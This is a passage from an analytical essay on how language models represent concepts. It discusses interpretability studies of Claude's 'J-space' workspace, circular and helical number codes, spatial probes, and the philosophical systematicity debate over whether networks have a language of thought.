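The averaging removes effects that depend on one context. Suppose slightly raising one number in h raises the score for "spider" at a rate of 2 in one prompt and 4 in another, but changes the score for "the" at rates of 6 and −6. The averages are 3 and 0, so the lens links that number to "spider" but not to "the".

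Each token gets its own direction, called a lens vector. A state belongs to the "J-space" if it is a sum of a few lens vectors, usually no more than 25, with no negative weights. When Claude reads "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, although neither the prompt nor the answer contains the word.

The researchers tested whether the model uses such entries by swapping them. If the lens vectors for "France" and "China" were (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), a swap would turn the state (5, 1, 7) into (1, 5, 7) and leave the 7 unchanged. Swapping "spider" for "ant" changed Claude's answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 two-step questions of this kind, the model's top-ranked answer fitted the new concept 70% of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

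These swaps could have worked because the vector for "spider" already contained a little of "8". But swapping the intermediate concept took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swapping the answers directly, which suggests the model works out the animal first.

### One country, several questions

Gurnee and colleagues next gave the model several prompts about France and made the same France-to-China swap in each. The answers changed to Beijing for the capital, Chinese for the language and Asia for the continent. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary of the research, adds that the currency became the yuan.

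The full test covered countries, months, animals and number words, with four questions per category and 12 swaps per question. The model ranked the swapped-in concept's answer first in 76 of 192 trials. Doubling the swap's strength, which would turn (5, 1, 7) into (−3, 9, 7), raised the count to 101. Swaps worked best for countries and worst for number words. They tended to fail when the original concept was only weakly present in the lens. The model may compute with small numbers outside the J-space, or the vectors it uses for them may not align with those for the number words.

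Anthropic argues that if Claude had a different copy of "France" for every type of question, a single edit could change no more than one answer. That doesn't quite follow, because a lens vector is an average over many contexts. The vector for "France" could combine separate directions, one for capitals and another for currencies, and swapping the whole vector would change every answer. Researchers could check by finding a part of the vector that changes the answer about the capital and testing whether the same part changes the answer about the currency.

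The uses go beyond these look-ups. Before Claude began the second line of a rhyming couplet, the lens showed the planned rhyme "fight". Swapping it for "light" changed "the coming fight" to "the morning light", so the planned word influenced the word before it. In another experiment, the model had to repeat or switch its last choice between A and B, depending on whether the outcome had made it "happy" or "sad". The lens showed "repeat" or "switch", and swapping them reversed the choice.

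Butlin, Shiller and colleagues, in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), accept that some of the model's representations are privileged in this way. They are less sure that these representations form a single stream. Some might be available for arithmetic and others for creative writing, through unrelated mechanisms. The lens would find both kinds, because it selects any representation that tends to influence future words.

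### A small share of the activity

The J-space accounts for less than 10% of the variation in the model's states. To test whether the rest could serve the same function, Gurnee and colleagues built concept vectors without using the lens, then split each into a part inside the J-space and a remainder. The J-space part made up only 6–7% of a typical vector's variance. But when the model had to name an item it had selected internally, swapping that part for another item's brought the new item into the top five answers in 59% of trials. Swapping the remainder, scaled to the same size, did so in 5%.

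For hidden steps in two-step questions, the figures were 61% for the part inside the J-space and 28% for the remainder. The 28% fell to 6% when the researchers held the relevant J-space entries at their original values, so most of the remainder's effect passed through the J-space.

They also suppressed the J-space by removing the ten most active lens vectors at each token, except those for words the model was about to say. Anthropic's summary describes this as deleting the J-space entirely, which is an exaggeration. The effects on Sonnet 4.5 under the heaviest suppression varied widely:

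| Little or no effect | Performance well below that of the intact Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|
| Multiple-choice knowledge questions | Trivia questions with free answers |
| Finding the odd one out | Completing analogies |
| Copying an answer out of a passage | Summarising a passage |
| Judging sentiment | Two-step questions |
| Judging whether a sentence is grammatical | Translation, sonnets and decoding a simple cipher |

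Gurnee and colleagues interpret this as a division between automatic and flexible processing. The trivia result doesn't fit that interpretation well, since recalling a single fact seems automatic. Every task in the left column also lets the model choose among given options or words, while the tasks in the right column require it to produce something.

A more controlled experiment supports their interpretation. The researchers gave the model a passage in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space. The model answered "French" when asked for the language, and it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language. But it continued the passage in Spanish when asked to, and it still detected when a sentence in the passage was in French. The results were similar across eight passages.

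The model therefore has more than one representation of the same content. It uses the one in the J-space to answer questions about the language, and something else keeps the text in Spanish. This limits inferential promiscuity, because editing the representation used to answer questions doesn't change other behaviour that depends on the same fact.

### Does the workspace hold sentences or a list?

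The paper says less about whether this workspace serves every language and modality. In its Chinese example, the model had to give the opposite of "small". The lens showed the English words "big" and "bigger" in the middle layers, and swapping them for "long" and "longer" changed the answer to the Chinese word for "long".

Neel Nanda, who leads a language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, suggests a less interesting explanation in his part of the commentary. The vectors for an English word and its Chinese translation may already be similar, and English words may get higher scores because they are more common. His group still replicated the multilingual results on Qwen 3.6 27B, with both the lens and swaps. It didn't replicate the poetry or arithmetic results, which could be due to mistakes in the replication or to a weaker model. On two-step questions, swapping the answer worked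 better than swapping the intermediate concept, so those results don't show that Qwen used the intermediate step.

In the paper's image example, the lens shows that the model has recognised a face. This is a readout, so it shows that a picture can put words into the J-space, but not that later layers use those words as they would if they came from a text. Gurnee and colleagues predict that models able to generate images could develop a visual part of the workspace, since their output would not be limited to words.

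The lens produces a ranked list of single tokens. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that a list of "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show how the concepts fit together, and they think it plausible that the model adds structure the lens can't detect. Butlin and colleagues suggest that the real workspace might have separate entries for a dog as agent and a dog as patient. Such entries would record who did what, but they would lack role-filler independence unless they shared a part for "dog".

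The word labels can also make the format seem language-like when it may not be. The researchers defined each direction by its effect on words, so every entry would have a word attached whatever the format. Those words don't show that the entries can combine into sentences.

Dehaene and Naccache, two neuroscientists who developed the workspace theory, see a closer connection to Fodor's idea. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), they propose that humans evolved a "quasi-symbolic language of thought" in their workspace that can build the complex structures of language, mathematics and music. They note that the lens's scores in Claude are "spiky", with a few tokens scoring far above the rest, as one would expect of a continuous system that imitates separate symbols.

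Gurnee and colleagues blended the embeddings of two country names in varying proportions in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___". In the early layers, the network's internal state changed gradually with the blend. From a little over a third of the way through the network, the state stayed close to one country or the other and switched abruptly between them. This is also good evidence that the states behave like separate symbols, but a language of thought needs rules for combining symbols too.

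### Can a shared code say "not"?

Negation is a simple test of whether shared representations can carry logic. Alhamoud and colleagues (2025) tested it for images and text in *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation*, using 79,000 examples that included captions describing what a picture does not show. Models such as CLIP often did no better than chance. Further training on millions of captions with negation improved the results, so some of the weakness comes from the training data.

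A list of concepts can express some negations. Suppose the first entry of a photo's vector is 1 if the photo shows a dog, and the second is 1 if it shows a cat. A caption vector of (−1, 1) could then mean "a cat but no dog", because its dot product is 1 with the vector for a photo of a cat alone and 0 with the vector for a photo of both.

But no caption vector (*a*, *b*) in this code can mean "a dog or a cat, but not both". A photo with only a dog would score *a*, one with only a cat *b*, one with neither 0, and one with both *a* + *b*. The two correct photos outrank the empty one only if *a* and *b* are positive, and then the photo with both animals scores highest. The code would need an extra number for that combination and another for every other pair, whereas a real "not" works on whatever it is combined with.

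Language models can do more than match captions. In *Truth is Universal* (2024), Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler looked for directions that separate true statements from false ones, and found that two are needed:

| Statement | First direction | Second direction |
|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | 1 | 1 |
| Paris is in Italy | −1 | −1 |
| Paris is not in Italy | 1 | −1 |
| Paris is not in France | −1 | 1 |

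The numbers are a simplified illustration. The first direction indicates whether a statement is true, with or without "not", while the second reverses when the statement is negative. A classifier trained only on positive statements may rely on the second direction and then get negative statements wrong. The first direction works for several topics, which suggests that the model represents the outcome of negation in a general way, but doesn't show that one component does the negating for every topic.

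The J-space experiments leave a similar gap. When Gurnee and colleagues told Claude to think about a concept, or not to think about it, while copying a sentence, the concept appeared among the top five lens words in nearly every trial under both instructions, so its presence didn't show which instruction the model had received. Words such as "damn" and "failure" often appeared under the negative instruction and never under the positive one, so the model did represent the difference somehow.

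Dehaene and Naccache describe a related test. Claude read about croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower. In one task it had to name the country this implied, and in the other it had to name a different country. Removing "France" from the early part of the workspace hardly affected the first task but made the model about five times as likely to fail at the second. The model apparently needed a representation of France to avoid naming it. However, the experiment removed only the concept being negated, so it did not test how the model represents negation itself.

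### Steps that depend on the topic and steps that don't

In *Moving beyond content-specific computation in artificial neural networks*, the philosopher Nicholas Shea (2023) distinguishes two kinds of computation. Some computations depend on what their particular representations are about. For example, the step from "spider" to "eight legs" works for spiders but would be a mistake for ants. Others are appropriate whatever the representations are about, such as the step from "A or B" and "not A" to "B".

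The France experiments combine the two kinds. The look-up from China to Beijing depends on the content, but moving "China" to where it is needed does not have to. Gurnee and colleagues identified a set of attention heads, 1% of those in the workspace layers, that copy J-space content from one token to later ones. When they disabled these heads, the rate at which the model reported a concept they had inserted fell from 0.54 to 0.09. Disabling the same number of randomly chosen heads caused no such fall.

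Butlin and colleagues consider this evidence inconclusive, because the heads could score high on average while carrying only parts of the J-space. Even a perfect copying system would not amount to logic, since it could move content on any subject to any destination without drawing a conclusion from it.

*The Geometry of Reasoning* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, ICLR 2026) looked for signs of logical form by keeping a proof's logic the same while changing its topic and language. The researchers recorded a vector for each step of the proof. The vectors' positions depended mainly on topic and language, but the changes from one step to the next were more alike when the logic was the same.

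Proofs about different topics can have very different representations and still move through the embedding space in the same way. Suppose the representation of a proof about weather moves from (10, 0) to (11, 2), and that of a proof about finance moves from (0, 10) to (1, 12). The starting points are at right angles, but both representations move by (1, 2). Similar wording might explain such a match, because proofs with the same form also tend to be worded alike. To show that the movement produces the conclusion, researchers would have to intervene on it.

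Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2024) found in *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks* that both people and models were better at logical problems when the right answer agreed with what they already believed. For example, the argument "all flowers need water; roses need water; so roses are flowers" is invalid, but it is easy to accept because its conclusion is true. If a network used only general rules, the topic wouldn't affect how well it reasons.

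The models in that study are now old, so their accuracy is a poor guide to current systems. Content effects rule out reasoning by form alone, but a reasoner that shows them may still have a general rule that competes with other influences. Suppose that a network scores an argument by adding 2 if it is valid and subtracting 2 if it isn't, then adding 1 if the conclusion is believable and subtracting 1 if it isn't, and accepts the argument if the total is positive. A valid argument gets 3 with a believable conclusion and 1 with an unbelievable one, so the network correctly accepts both, but a little noise will cause more errors in the second case.

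### Silent reasoning and reasoning on the page

Current language models often write out their reasoning before they answer, and that text may supply the logical form. If a model has written "The key is in the desk or the drawer. It is not in the desk", the text contains both premises, with their logic expressed by the English words "or" and "not". The network still has to interpret these words correctly, but it doesn't need to store them in an inner sentence.

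Gurnee and colleagues suppressed the J-space while the model worked on school mathematics problems. Its performance fell much less when it could write down its working than when it had to answer directly. They conclude that the written steps replace some of what the model would otherwise have to keep in the J-space.

Claude can also do some steps without writing them out. For (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens showed 21, then 42, then 49 in successive layers of Opus 4.5. Written explanations can be wrong about these steps. Dehaene and Naccache cite earlier Anthropic work in which a model's account of how it had added two numbers bore little relation to the method it had used.

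Silent reasoning has limited capacity, however. When the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six were in the J-space at once, and only one or two in any single layer. With words from one category, nearly all 80 could appear, including some the model hadn't read yet, so the lens was probably showing the category rather than a memory of each word. An argument with several unrelated premises could quickly exceed this limit. Premises that are written out remain available, because attention can return to any earlier token.

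## Is some of the shared content represented in an analog or map-like way?

Swapping "France" for "China" treats each concept as a separate item, much like a word. But days of the week form a cycle, numbers form a line, and cities have positions relative to one another. A network could represent these relations by arranging its vectors in the same way. Its code would then be more like a thermometer or a map than a sentence, even if it were shared across every language and modality.

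### Seven days on a circle

Suppose that a network spaces the days of the week evenly around a circle, 360/7 or about 51.4 degrees apart:

| Mon | Tue | Wed | Thu | Fri | Sat | Sun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 51.4° | 102.9° | 154.3° | 205.7° | 257.1° | 308.6° |

To find the day four days after Friday, the network can rotate Friday's vector by four steps, or 205.7 degrees. Friday is already at 205.7 degrees, so the vector ends at 411.4 degrees, which is one full turn plus 51.4 degrees, the angle for Tuesday. In coordinates, the rotation takes (−0.90, −0.43) to (0.62, 0.78). The same rotation works from every day, so the network needs no extra rule for starting a new week.

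*A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) describes a small network that researchers trained only on modular addition, in which sums start again from zero when they reach a fixed number, as the hours do on a clock. The network learned to represent each number as an angle and add the angles.

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, grouped sparse autoencoder features that point in similar directions in ordinary language models. Some groups arranged the days or the months in order around a circle. They then gave the models prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 day questions and 125 of 144 month questions correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. GPT-2 also has the circles, but it answered only 8 and 10 correctly, about as many as it would by guessing. Finding a circle in a network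 therefore doesn't show that the network can calculate with it.

Engels and colleagues tested whether Mistral and Llama use their circles. In the vector at the word for the starting day or month, they changed the position on the circle to that of another day or month and set the rest of the vector to its average over all prompts. In the early layers, this affected the answer almost as much as replacing the whole vector. They also tried positions inside and outside Mistral's weekday circle and found that the answer depended mainly on the angle.

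Later layers therefore use the circle to identify the starting day. But they could do that without using rotation to find the answer, just as someone can read "Friday" off a circular calendar and then count forward on their fingers.

### Six months after August

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B answers questions about months using something like ordinary addition. When asked for the month six months after August, it treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 to February.

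The evidence comes from swapping parts of the model's internal state between month questions and plain sums. When the researchers inserted the part that carries the answer to "6+8=" into a month question, the model tended to answer "February". States from month questions made the model answer plain sums with the number the researchers predicted in over 60% of cases, if we count a strange set of answers that were exactly 100 too high. Two month questions with the answer March can have different sums, such as 3 and 15. A rotation around a twelve-month circle would erase that difference, but the inserted states produced different numbers.

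The timing also counts against rotation. The model combines the month and the number at layer 18, but the researchers couldn't reliably find a circle for the answer until layers 22 to 25. They found a circle for the starting month throughout, so their results are compatible with those of Engels and colleagues. The researchers tested only Llama and only forward steps, so other models may rotate, and Llama may handle "four months before July" differently.

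### Is there anything between Monday and Tuesday?

On a thermometer, a height between two marks stands for a temperature between them. If the weekday circle worked like this, a point between Monday and Tuesday might stand for late on Monday. Engels and colleagues found some support for this in Mistral, where "very late on Monday" shifted the vector towards Tuesday and "very early on Monday" shifted it towards Sunday.

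Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, fitted a smooth curve through Llama's average vectors for the seven days of the week. When they moved the model's state along this curve from one day to another, its answer passed through the days in between. When they moved the state in a straight line instead, the answer jumped between days that aren't neighbours. Distances along the curve also matched distances between the model's output probabilities better than straight-line distances did. For days, the correlation was 0.99 for distances along the curve and 0.89 for straight-line distances. For people's ages, the correlations were 0.999 and 0.36.

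However, Wurgaft and colleagues intervened at layer 28 of 32, where little processing remains before the output. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) moved the model's state around the circle of days at layer 2. The output hardly changed near each day's position and changed quickly between days, so the model behaved as if it had seven separate states.

They also tested whether the gaps between days on the circle represent anything. Clock times moved the vector by at most 6.3 degrees around the circle, compared with 44 to 60 degrees between neighbouring days, and phrases like "very rainy" moved it about as far as clock times did. With prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", moving the state halfway to the next day changed the predicted hour by about a minute, while moving it equally far in a direction off the circle changed the prediction by one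 to two hours. So the model represents the time of day, but not in the gaps between days. Uncertainty between two days moved the vector towards the centre of the circle rather than into the gap between them.

The weekday circle is therefore more like a set of discrete steps than a continuous scale, perhaps because days are discrete. Gupta and colleagues leave continuous contents such as colour to future work.

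### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found a combination of a line and several circles in the way GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B represent numbers up to 99. They approximated the vector for a number a as a weighted combination of

a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T)

with a separate cosine and sine for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100. T is the period, or how many numbers it takes to go once around a circle. The circle with period 10 records the last digit, and the one with period 2 records whether the number is odd. Combining a circle with the line gives a helix, shaped like a spiral staircase on which each number is one step further up and around.

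To add 8 and 6, a network can add their angles on each circle. On the circle with period 10, one step is 36 degrees:

8 × 36° + 6 × 36° = 504° = 360° + 4 × 36°

so the answer ends in 4. On the circle with period 100, one step is 3.6 degrees, and the angles add up to 50.4 degrees, or 14 steps. The larger circle would be enough if the network were perfectly accurate, but 14 and 15 are only 3.6 degrees apart on it. On the circle with period 2, they are on opposite sides.

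Kantamneni and Tegmark tested whether GPT-J uses this structure by replacing a number's vector with the closest point on the fitted helix. The original vector raised the score for the right sum by 8.34, and the helix point raised it by 7.21. A replacement built from the same number of directions, chosen only because the vectors vary most along them, raised it by 6.13. The helix did worse than those directions on integer division, multiplication by 1.5 and a simple equation, so it probably isn't the model's only representation of number.

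The circles also appear in Llama's month calculations. Feucht and colleagues traced the addition to 28 neurons, about 0.2% of those in the MLP at layer 18. The neurons form groups, one for each period, and each group's outputs add up to a vector that points to the sum's position on its circle. Switching off all 28 reduced accuracy on plain addition from 95% to 24%. Setting the circles to a different sum also changed the model's answers about months, days and hours, although the signal had to be ten times as strong as usual. Here the model does use the geometry, because the sum depends on the angles.

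The code is only partly analog, however. In an analog code, numbers are hard to tell apart when their ratio is close to 1. The circles with periods 2, 5 and 10 make such numbers easier to tell apart, and they work more like decimal digits written as angles. When Feucht and colleagues switched off just the two neurons for odd and even, the model gave more probability to the numbers on either side of the right one.

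Other evidence looks more analog. *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (2026) compared the distances between the vectors of different numbers. The logarithm of a number's size explained 55–63% of the variation in these distances, and the number of digits explained 8–15%. On a logarithmic scale, 10 is as far from 20 as 20 is from 40, which is the pattern the ratio test is meant to detect. But a model's vectors could have these similarities without the model using them to compare quantities. GPT-J's main number line also breaks sharply at 100, where numbers gain a third digit, and such a break would be unexpected if the line encoded only size.

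### Places and dates as coordinates

A map needs at least two dimensions, such as latitude and longitude. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, gave Llama-2 models the names of tens of thousands of places and trained linear probes to predict both coordinates from the models' vectors. With the largest model, the probes explained 91% of the variation for places around the world, 86% for the United States and 36% for New York City. Similar probes on the same model explained 84% of the variation in when historical figures died.

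A probe can create a map that the network doesn't have. Suppose the network has one direction for "in France" and another for "in Japan", and nothing else about location. A probe can learn to assign each direction the right latitude and longitude, and so place Paris in France and Tokyo in Japan. To check for this, Gurnee and Tegmark left out one country at a time when training the probe. For each place, they measured the share of other places that the probe put closer to that place's true location than it put the place itself. For the largest model, this share rose from 7% to 16% when the place's country was left out, compared with 50% for random guesses. The probe tended to put a missing country in the right direction but at the wrong distance. Gurnee and Tegmark consider this only weak evidence that the model itself represents location.

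*Can LLMs Learn to Map the World from Local Descriptions?* (2025) used a model that had learned how places lie relative to one another. A decoder could recover absolute coordinates from the model's vectors, even for places left out of the decoder's training. A map would allow this, since enough local distances determine the whole layout. But the decoder was a nonlinear network, so it may have computed part of the layout itself.

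Williams points out that a network's structure may match one thing only because it matches another, so even a real correspondence with geography could have another source. If writers tend to mention neighbouring cities together, for example, a network that tracks which names occur together will produce something like a map. To show that the network uses the layout as a map, researchers would have to run the test described earlier, in which they move one city's represented position. Gurnee and Tegmark identified single neurons that track space or time and report simple interventions on them, but a neuron can affect a network's output without being part of a map.

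### Counting characters on a curve

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025), a study of how Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks lines, comes closer to showing an analog quantity in use. Many documents have a fixed maximum line width, so to predict where a line will end, the model has to track how many characters the line already contains. It has to do this from tokens of varying length, because it doesn't receive individual characters. The researchers found that the model represents the count as a position along a curve. Different features are active on different stretches of the curve, and the researchers compare them to place cells, brain cells that are active when an animal is in a particular place.

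Attention heads then "twist" the curve to estimate how much room is left. As a simplified example, suppose the count and the line width are both angles, with 3 degrees per character. A width of 80 is at 240 degrees and a count of 72 is at 216 degrees. If an attention head turns every count by 24 degrees, the count and the width line up exactly when eight characters are left, and their inner product is cos 0° = 1. After only 60 characters, the turned count is at 204 degrees, and the inner product is cos 36°, or 0.81. The head can therefore detect that the end of the line is near without using digits.

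The researchers support their account with causal interventions and also found character sequences that disrupt the count. This is probably the clearest case of an analog code described here, since the model compares two amounts by comparing two positions. But its content is narrow, since the curve tracks the length of a line of text. Further experiments would have to show whether the model uses it to count anything else.

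### Every vector space has distances

Any set of vectors, even a random one, has distances and angles between its members. If that were enough to make a representation picture-like or map-like, every neural network would have such representations, and calling a network's representations iconic would not distinguish it from any other network.

In *Formats of representation in large language models*, Mallory says that distances between embeddings represent something only if the network computes with them. Mallory argues that transformers can do this because their attention heads calculate inner products between vectors. Older recurrent networks compress all their input so far into a single vector and have no operation for comparing one embedding with another.

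This answer needs a further condition, because attention compares vectors whatever they represent. The network's success also has to depend on the match between its geometry and the world. Suppose Tuesday and Thursday trade places on the weekday circle. A network that has learned all 49 answers separately can relabel the two points and do as well as before. A network that adds four days to Friday by rotating it 205.7 degrees will now land on Thursday instead of Tuesday. The order of the days on the circle explains why a network gets the right answer only in the second case.

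By this standard, the number circles in Llama-3.1-8B represent numbers through their geometry. The model's weekday circle doesn't appear to represent days this way when the model adds days, although the model reads the starting day from it. The probes for latitude and longitude don't settle whether location is represented this way.

Even if a network uses the geometry of its embeddings, that geometry need not be iconic. The parts of an iconic representation stand for parts of what it represents. A road map, for example, shows Paris and Rome at once, and each part of the map shows part of the region. When a network processes the word "Paris", its vector for that word gives at most one position, like a thermometer that shows one temperature at a time. The layout of Europe appears only when a researcher collects the vectors for many cities. If a prompt mentions both Paris and Rome, attention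 can compare their vectors, but neither vector depicts a part of Europe.

For this reason, "analog" fits the evidence better than "iconic", and "map-like" fits it only loosely. In *Frames of Discovery and the Format of Cognitive Representation*, Coelho Mollo and Vernazzani point out that an internal format may have no clear public counterpart. Decimal digits represented as angles are a good candidate for such a format.

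### Is the geometry shared?

Most of these experiments used English prompts, and the best evidence of sharing is across notations. In the study by Feucht and colleagues, the sums contained digits, while the other questions contained number words, month names, day names or times such as 13:00. Of the 28 addition neurons, 16 were also important for months and 15 for weekdays. The researchers could also swap states between plain sums and the other tasks, which is evidence that the states are interchangeable and not just similar in shape.

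Evidence across languages is weaker. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* gave a model the sequence "Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday, Thursday" in five languages and found multilingual clusters of features in the middle layers. But a model can continue that sequence from memory, and the clusters don't show whether the five languages share a circular representation of the days. A direct test would take the position of "vendredi" on the circle from a French prompt, insert it into an English question about another day, and check whether the model counts from Friday instead.

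Good results on multilingual mathematics tests don't settle the matter for numbers either. *The Effect of Scripts and Formats on LLM Numeracy* (2026) points out that a widely used test translates the words of each problem but keeps the digits 0 to 9, so every language version uses the same number notation.

*Do LLMs Build World Models From Text?* (2026) notes that nobody had systematically tested whether the ability to work out spatial layouts from text carries over between very different languages. It tests 13 models on descriptions of household scenes in eight languages, but examines only their answers, not their internal states. *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (2026) examines the internal states of two families of models on spatial tasks in English, Chinese and Arabic. In work of this kind, a probe trained separately for each language could succeed even if each language had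 its own map, so it would be more informative to train a probe on Arabic and test it on English.

Separately trained models also converge on similar number geometry. According to *Convergent Evolution* (2026), transformers, older recurrent networks and even simple word embeddings all develop patterns with periods of 2, 5 and 10 in their representations of numbers. But only some of these models separate the numbers well enough for a linear classifier to read off, say, the last digit. So the pattern can be present without being usable, and when two models do match, their coordinates correspond, but they don't share a single code.

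The most suggestive result between images and text concerns quantity. *Unveiling the Visual Counting Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models* (2026) trained a model to judge whether an image and a list of characters contained the same number of items, using images of up to 49 items. When shown images with 50 to 99 items, the model could not name the right number for any of them, but it still judged whether image and list matched with more than 70% accuracy. As with people who compare beeps with dots, it isn't clear whether the model uses one magnitude for both formats or a separate one for each. Finding out would require swapping internal states.

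Wurgaft and colleagues also steered a video-prediction model along a curve that corresponds to the position of a simulated car. This result shows similar geometry in another modality, but in a different network, so the two networks cannot share a code.

### Analog values in language-like roles

A person who says "I caught a fish this big" while holding their hands a metre apart puts an analog value into a sentence. The distance between the hands represents a length, and the grammar determines that it is the fish's length. A network could do the same by binding a position on a circle or a line to a role.

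Take a message that a meeting has moved from Friday to Tuesday. With (1, 0) for the role "old day" and (0, 1) for "new day", the tensor product from the earlier example gives

Friday ⊗ (1, 0) + Tuesday ⊗ (0, 1) = (−0.90, 0.62; −0.43, 0.78)

where the semicolon again separates two rows. A later layer can multiply each row by (1, 0) to recover (−0.90, −0.43), the vector for Friday. It can then compare Friday's angle with Tuesday's and find that the meeting is four days later. The first step depends on the roles and the second on the geometry.

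Llama-3.1-8B appears to combine sentence-like and map-like representation in a limited way. Feucht and colleagues could replace either the starting month or the number of months just before the model added them, with over 95% accuracy. For example, when they inserted October from another prompt into "two months after April", the model answered "December". The model therefore represents the starting month and the number of months separately, as a sentence does, and then adds them using circular representations.

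These roles may still fall short of role-filler independence. Many of the addition neurons use different directions to read the starting point and the distance, so the model may represent 6 one way when it stands for June and another way when it stands for six months.

Mallory argues that we have no reason to expect a transformer to use a single format, since natural languages and nervous systems also combine several. If so, a model's representation of "six months after August" could be partly language-like and partly analog.

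## If networks have such structure, is it a language of thought?

Researchers have found that some networks contain parts that combine by rule, though the networks store them in vectors rather than in strings of symbols. Decades before anyone could look for these parts, philosophers were arguing about whether such a network would have a language of thought.

### The implementation dilemma

In 1988, Fodor and Pylyshyn challenged connectionism, the programme of explaining thought with neural networks. They started from the systematicity of thought. For example, anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. A classical theory, on which thinking is the manipulation of symbols, easily explains this because both thoughts consist of the same symbols combined by the same rule.

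McLaughlin (2009) explains in *Systematicity redux* that connectionists face a dilemma. If networks can't explain systematicity, connectionism is not an adequate theory of how the mind is organised. If they explain it by implementing a language of thought, connectionism is not an alternative to Fodor's hypothesis. A network would implement a language of thought in the way a chip implements a chess program. The transistors make the program run, but the program explains why the computer castled.

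The dilemma is about theories of the human mind, but it has a consequence for language models. If implementing classical symbols is the only way to be systematic, any network that is reliably systematic has a language of thought, and we can tell without examining its internals. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands* (2026) is a recent defense of the challenge.

Millière's *Philosophy of Cognitive Science in the Age of Deep Learning* (2024) describes two common replies. Some connectionists say that human thought is less systematic than Fodor and Pylyshyn assumed, so networks shouldn't have to meet a higher standard than people do. Others, including Smolensky, say that a network can have structured representations without being a classical system. Its representations would then need to have parts in some way other than by containing symbols.

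### Codes that contain their parts and codes that don't

In 1990, the philosopher Tim van Gelder distinguished two kinds of compositionality. In concatenative compositionality, the whole contains its parts, as the written word "CAB" contains the letter C. A code has only functional compositionality if reliable general procedures can build the whole from its parts and recover those parts, even though the whole doesn't contain them.

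A trick from mathematical logic shows the difference. Let A be 1, B be 2 and C be 3. To encode a two-letter list, use the first letter as the power of 2 and the second as the power of 3, then multiply:

CA = 2³ × 3¹ = 24

AC = 2¹ × 3³ = 54

The numeral "24" contains neither a C nor an A, but factorising 24 into 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 recovers the list CA, because the three 2s encode C and the single 3 encodes A. The same procedure decodes every other list.

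A system can even work on this code without decoding it. Dividing by 4 removes two factors of 2, which changes the first letter from C to A whatever the second letter is. It turns 24 (CA) into 6 (AA) and 216 (CC) into 54 (AC).

Smolensky's tensor products are a code of this kind, since a later layer can recover the cat's vector from the product even though that vector is not a piece of it. Van Gelder concluded that networks can have compositional representations without implementing a classical language of thought, whose symbols must contain their parts. Several connectionist models were supposed to meet Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge, but *On being systematically connectionist* (1994) said that it was generally unclear whether they did.

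### Do recoverable parts do any work?

Fodor and McLaughlin (1991), in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity*, objected that the parts of a representation can't cause anything if they are merely recoverable from it. A classical machine that has the symbol "A and B" also has the symbol "A", which can trigger the next step. A network that has a tensor product no longer has the vectors that went into it, so they argued that those vectors can't affect what the network does next, even if they could be recovered.

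A vector can also be split into a sum of other vectors in endlessly many ways, and nothing in the vector itself makes one of these sums the real one. For example, (5, 1) is (3, 0) + (2, 1) and also (4, 4) + (1, −3).

Fodor and McLaughlin also objected that connectionism doesn't guarantee systematicity. Someone could wire a network to represent both "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John", but could also wire it to represent only one of them. Critics replied that classical systems have the same problem, because a programmer can write a rule that accepts "John" only as the lover. On either theory, something else has to explain why minds are systematic. For artificial networks the obvious candidate is training, but training doesn't always produce systematic behaviour, as shown by the networks trained on sentences with "hedgehog" only as a subject.

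Smolensky answered the causal objection by arguing that the activity of individual units causes a network's behaviour, while the symbolic structure encoded in that activity explains why its answers are systematic. Similarly, the rules of arithmetic explain what a calculator displays, even though only voltages drive its circuits. On Smolensky's account, the vectors encode classical trees, the branching structures that show how words group into phrases. Fodor (1997), in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity (Continued)*, objected that encoding a tree is not enough, because the thinker has to have the tree itself.

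McCoy and colleagues point out that an edit such as moving "clever" to another noun changes every number in the state, just as dividing by 4 changes the whole numeral "24". Yet in the editing experiments on GPT-OSS, the model's answer usually changed only in the way that moving one adjective should change it. On a widely held view, a cause is something that changes the effect in a regular way when someone alters it, and by that standard the recoverable parts are causes.

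The experiments also help with the problem that a state can be written as a sum in endlessly many ways. Different ways of dividing a state predict that different edits will work, and not all of the edits did. Edits that followed word order but ignored the grammar of a prepositional phrase nearly always failed. So the model's behaviour favours some ways of dividing its states over others.

Fodor and McLaughlin could still reply that the whole edited vector caused the new answer, and that the formula only told the researchers which vector to insert. This reply is reasonable for now, since McCoy and colleagues leave it to future work to find out how later parts of the network process the structure. The reply would be much weaker if someone found a component that extracts the subject's adjective from the state, whatever the adjective is, and passes it on. But if that component wrote the adjective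 into separate coordinates, the network would contain the adjective as a distinct part from then on, and a classicist could claim that the result supports their view.

### Do networks implement symbols or only approximate them?

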